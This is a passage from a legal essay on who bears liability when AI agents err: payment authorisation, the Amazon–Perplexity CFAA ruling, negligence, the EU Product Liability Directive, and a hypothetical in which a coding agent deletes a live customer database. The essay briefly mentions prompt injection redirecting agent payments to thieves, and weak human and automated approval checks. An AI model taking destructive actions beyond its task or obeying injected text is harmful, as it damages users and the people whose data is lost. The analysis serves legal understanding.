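Section 10 of UETA, which West Virginia enacted as *Effect of change or error*, also lets an individual cancel the effect of an error they made while dealing with another party's software, if that software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly and return what they received, without having benefited from it.

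Section 10 fits a person who types the wrong month into an airline's booking bot. It fits an agent's mistake much less well, because the user's software made the error, not the user. The airline probably also showed a summary page before payment, but only the agent may have seen it, and it is unsettled whether a page read only by software counts as a chance to correct the date. If section 10 doesn't apply, the user has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps most when the seller should have noticed the error, as with an order for 90 seats from someone travelling alone.

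In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Chopra and White propose applying the law of agency to software, treating it less like a tool and more like an employee sent to do the shopping. Under that law, a purchase beyond the representative's instructions binds the person only if the seller could reasonably believe that the representative had permission. The airline would still win a dispute over the April ticket, since nothing about it looks odd, but might lose one over the 90 seats.

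### Is a payment by an agent authorised?

A user who is bound to the airline might still seek the money back from their bank. Their rights against the bank depend on whether the payment was authorised.

| Rules | What makes a payment unauthorised | What the user can lose if it was |
|---|---|---|
| US debit cards and transfers (Electronic Fund Transfer Act) | Another person made it without actual authority, and the user got no benefit | $50 if they report a lost card quickly; $500 or more if they don't |
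| US credit cards (Truth in Lending Act) | Another person made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the user got no benefit | $50 |
| EU (second Payment Services Directive) | The payer didn't consent | €50, or everything if the payer was grossly negligent |
| UK (Payment Services Regulations 2017) | The payer didn't consent | £35, or everything if the payer was grossly negligent |

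Under the official commentary to the American debit rules, a cardholder who lends a relative their card for groceries is fully liable if the relative buys a television, unless the cardholder has already told the bank that the relative no longer has permission. An AI agent isn't a person, so a bank could argue that the user made the payment with a tool. If a court treated the agent like the relative instead, the user would still bear the loss.

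The user has a better case if a prompt injection makes the agent send the money to a thief. The thief had no authority and the user got nothing, which fits the definition of an unauthorised payment. But the point is unsettled, and a bank could contest the claim because the user's own agent made the payment with details the user had supplied.

In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form they agreed with their bank. For many online payments, the bank must also check the payer's identity in two ways and tie that check to the amount and the recipient. A user who confirms "€89 to the airline" in a banking app has authorised the payment even if the ticket is for the wrong month, so their dispute is with the airline. If the agent pays with a stored card and the bank doesn't ask the user anything, the bank has more to prove, because a record that someone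 used the card isn't necessarily proof of consent. It is unsettled whether "book me the cheapest flight" is consent to whatever payment follows.

EU payers also have a limited right to a refund of an authorised card payment. They can claim within eight weeks if they didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. This could help someone who expected a hotel to charge €90 but was charged €900 after their agent approved the payment without a fixed amount.

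### Permission to enter a website

A user can approve an agent's visit to a shop that doesn't want agents. Amazon sued Perplexity because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped in customers' Amazon accounts at their request. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

In the first ruling, which favored Amazon, a user's approval wasn't enough. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, writing that it entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) warned that agents could break the law by entering accounts on a site that prohibits agents,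 even with the user's permission.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the reasoning:

1. The CFAA applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, which means a person and not a piece of software.
2. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.
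3. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers don't.
4. The user therefore accessed Amazon, with Perplexity's help, and Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026).

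The ruling doesn't establish that a user's permission is enough. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the court didn't decide whether access was authorised, because it found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon at all. The ruling was also on a temporary ban, not a final judgment, and the judges left open claims based on contract or tort, the law of civil wrongs.

Even when users give the same approval, the result could depend on where an agent's browser runs. Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser, much as Comet does. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's computers, which contact the website directly, and the court suggested that this might make the company the one that accesses the site.

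The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position in court, thinks the ruling is legally and technically right because users operate the tool. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, is less sure that the ruling settles much. He expects courts to examine how much each company helps its users and, past some undefined point, to treat the company as the legally relevant actor. That could produce inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

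Goldman also asks how the ruling affects users. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon has since used those terms against Muse, an assistant from Meta. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse with a popup that said the agent's access breached conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The next day, Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity, accusing the company of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both actions rest on contract law. A user who clicks "always allow" for a shopping site may therefore be breaching the shop's terms, and no harness checks for this.

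### When is an approval careless?

If an action the user approved harms someone else, the injured person may claim that the user was negligent. California's general rule is typical. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it as holding people responsible for harm they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the harm on themselves.

Ordinary care means what a reasonably careful person would do. Evidence about approval fatigue helps both sides. A user could point out that 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so missing one is normal. But common behaviour can still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't either.

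A court would probably look at what the prompt showed and what was at stake. Approving `python3 setup.py` when the danger was inside the script is easier to excuse than approving a command that names a live customer database. A user who connected the agent to the live system without a backup may already have been careless, in which case that decision matters more than the later approval.

In California, defendants can't argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, in effect since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, including the vendor, the employer and the person who typed the request.

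The law doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The injured person still has to prove a claim, and defendants can dispute what caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. According to the bill's summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also offer evidence that another party was at fault. An employer can therefore argue that the vendor's reviewer failed, and the vendor can argue that the employer gave the agent too much access, but neither can argue that the agent acted alone. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares.

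### When is the product defective?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they weren't at fault, so an injured person won't always need to prove that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product, even when customers use it as an online service, and counts AI providers as manufacturers (Council of the European Union, 2024). It exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially, which could leave users of some volunteer-built agents without a claim.

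The Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*). It has been in force since 8 December 2024, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law (EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*). Claimants normally have to rely on that national law. If a country misses the deadline, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but a user can't simply sue a private company on the Directive's text.

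The 1985 directive still covers most of today's agents because they went on the market before the new directive applies. An update can bring a product under the new directive if it is a "substantial modification", for example one that changes what the product does in a way its maker hadn't foreseen and also increases the risk. Replacing the model inside a coding agent might qualify, but a routine bug fix wouldn't. Courts will have to decide which updates to software that changes every week count as substantial modifications.

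**Safety and inattention.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider its design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. The preamble, which guides how courts read the rules, counts foreseeable misuse as foreseeable use, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. Also under the preamble, a warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

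Approval fatigue looks much like the machine operator's lapse. An injured user could argue that a vendor who knows that people approve nearly everything can't design a product whose safety depends on careful reading. The vendor could reply that the user had a sandbox, deny rules and an automated reviewer available, and that any agent able to delete files carries some risk. No court has yet ruled on that argument under the new Directive. The user also couldn't win just by pointing to a safer later version, because a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective.

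Under the Directive, a court also considers whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" has failed to do so. The preamble's example is a smoke alarm. An automated reviewer has that purpose, but it comes as part of an agent whose main purpose is to get work done. A claimant would have to persuade a court to judge the reviewer separately, as a component.

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the court has to presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it. This could help a user whose folder is missing and who can't find out why the reviewer approved the deletion.

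A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. But it can't reduce the manufacturer's liability just because a third party also contributed to the harm. If an attacker's hidden text exploits a defect in an agent, the manufacturer still owes the full amount.

The Directive does not cover many of the losses that agents cause. It compensates only people, not companies, and it excludes data used for work even if the owner also uses it privately.

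| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Family photos deleted from a home computer | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| A freelancer's client files | No, because the freelancer uses them for work |
| A family budget that also contains business expenses | No, for the same reason |
| A ticket for the wrong month | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Private messages sent to a stranger | No, though data protection law may apply |

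Coding agents mostly work on professional data, so the Directive will do far more for people whose home agent deletes their photos than for the small firm that loses its client's survey.

US law is less clear. Product liability is mainly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but the ruling came early in the case, which concerned harm to a child. Many states also limit negligence and product claims for purely financial losses, so businesses rely mostly on their contracts.

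### What a contract can and can't move

A vendor's contract can still shift a loss from one party to the other. American courts often enforce liability caps between businesses, though many make exceptions for gross negligence or deliberate harm. A company that accepted a clause excluding lost data would probably have trouble getting the vendor to compensate it for a lost database, even if it could show that the reviewer had made an obvious mistake.

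For claims it covers, the EU Directive doesn't let a manufacturer use a contract to limit or exclude what it owes an injured person, and national law can't impose a financial ceiling either. A home user in the EU who loses photos worth €4,000 because of a defective agent could therefore claim the full amount, even if the terms set a cap of $100. The same user couldn't use the Directive to avoid a cap on a claim for lost business files.

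Other consumer laws fill some of the gaps. Under EU law, unfair standard terms do not bind consumers. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumers a remedy if digital content they bought damages their device or other digital content, provided reasonable care by the trader would have prevented the damage. It is less certain whether an agent that runs mostly on a vendor's servers is "digital content" or a service, which is subject to different rules.

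A contract also can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. If an agent deletes a client's data, the client can sue the vendor without being bound by the liability cap in the user's subscription. The user may have promised to repay the vendor for such claims, but that promise affects only who finally pays.

### A legal duty to pay attention

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating approval prompts themselves. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

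This standard would be hard to meet with a prompt that just shows shell commands and a "yes" button, but most everyday agents don't have to meet it. Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on what it is used for, and high-risk uses include choosing job applicants and judging creditworthiness. An agent that ranks job candidates for a shop is probably high-risk, but a coding agent that tidies the shop's database normally isn't.

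The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Article 14 doesn't itself entitle anyone to compensation. It could still matter in a claim under the Product Liability Directive, because a court presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The European Commission proposed a directive to make negligence claims about AI easier but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on national law.

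### A deleted customer database

Suppose a company that prints photo books keeps its customers' orders and uploaded family albums in one database. An employee asks a coding agent to "clear out the old test records", and the agent runs a command that deletes the live database. The latest backup is three months old. The company loses $200,000 in sales, and some customers lose photos they had stored nowhere else.

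The permission mode changes each party's arguments.

| Party | Manual approval | Automated reviewer | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Weak if the prompt named the live database; stronger if a script hid it | Stronger, having never seen the command, though the request was vague | Weak if they chose the mode against company rules; stronger if the company set it up |
| Employer | Weak if prompts were the only protection for live data | Stronger if it had also limited the agent's access and tested its backups | Weakest, since it could have disabled the mode or required a container |
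| Vendor | Stronger because a person decided; weaker if the prompt was uninformative | Weakest, since its own model approved the command | Strongest, if the warning was clear and the remaining protections worked |

The permission mode makes little difference to the company's liability to its customers. An employer is generally responsible for an employee's carelessness at work, so the company can't avoid liability by producing a log of the employee's approval. If an automated reviewer allowed the deletion, the company still chose to give the agent access to the only current copy of the data. In California, it couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. Having only a three-month-old backup would probably weaken its defense in all three modes.

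The mode matters more in a dispute between the company and the vendor, but the contract may end that dispute early. The EU Directive doesn't help the company, because the company isn't a natural person and the data it lost was professional. It would have to argue that the vendor broke a promise in the contract or documentation. That argument is strongest if the reviewer ignored a block the vendor had described as certain, and weakest in bypass mode, where the vendor promised almost nothing.

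Customers in the EU might be able to claim directly from the vendor for their lost albums. They would have to show that the agent was defective, which is easier if its own reviewer approved an obviously destructive command. They would also have to show that the albums weren't professional data. The photos are private to the customers, but the company used them in its business, and the Directive doesn't clearly settle whose use counts.

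If the customers overcame both obstacles, the vendor would owe them the full amount despite the employee's approval, because the employee is a third party to the customers. The vendor might recover part of that amount from the company. By contrast, suppose a home user carelessly approves the deletion of their own albums, worth €4,000. If the agent was defective but a court put half the blame on the user, the vendor might pay only €2,000.

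The company could discipline the employee or, in some countries, claim part of the loss from them. Many legal systems limit such claims, especially for ordinary mistakes. The employee's best argument would be that the company chose the mode, the access and the workload, and relied on one tired person to catch the error.

### Where scholars disagree

Legal scholars disagree about how much the law can rely on human supervision. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that courts should judge AI by objective standards, because software has no intentions to examine. The people and companies that design and use it would be responsible for keeping its risks reasonable. Under this approach, neither the company using the agent nor the vendor could excuse the deleted database by showing that nobody meant to delete it.

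In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt is more doubtful that the usual ways of controlling a human representative will work on AI agents. An employer can monitor an employee, reward good work and punish bad work. But an AI agent may act too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to monitor, and it doesn't respond to pay or the fear of dismissal. If Kolt is right, a legal duty on users to supervise every action would prevent few accidents and would mostly assign blame after they happen.

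If liability falls on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply, as one economic argument recommends, the liable party will vary from case to case. The photo company could have made a nightly backup for a few dollars, but only the vendor could have improved the reviewer, and one improvement would protect every customer. Dividing the loss by fault would give both a reason to act, but courts would have to investigate each accident in detail, which may cost more than a small claim is worth.

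Goldman sees a similar trade-off in the Amazon dispute. If websites could enforce every ban on agents against users, people might face serious legal risk for ordinary browsing. If they couldn't, a site would have no legal backing even for a clear and reasonable wish to keep agents out.

The Ninth Circuit's description of the agent as a tool doesn't resolve these disagreements, because responsibility for a tool can fall on both its user and its manufacturer. For example, a chainsaw's user is responsible for where they point it, but the manufacturer can still be liable if the brake fails.
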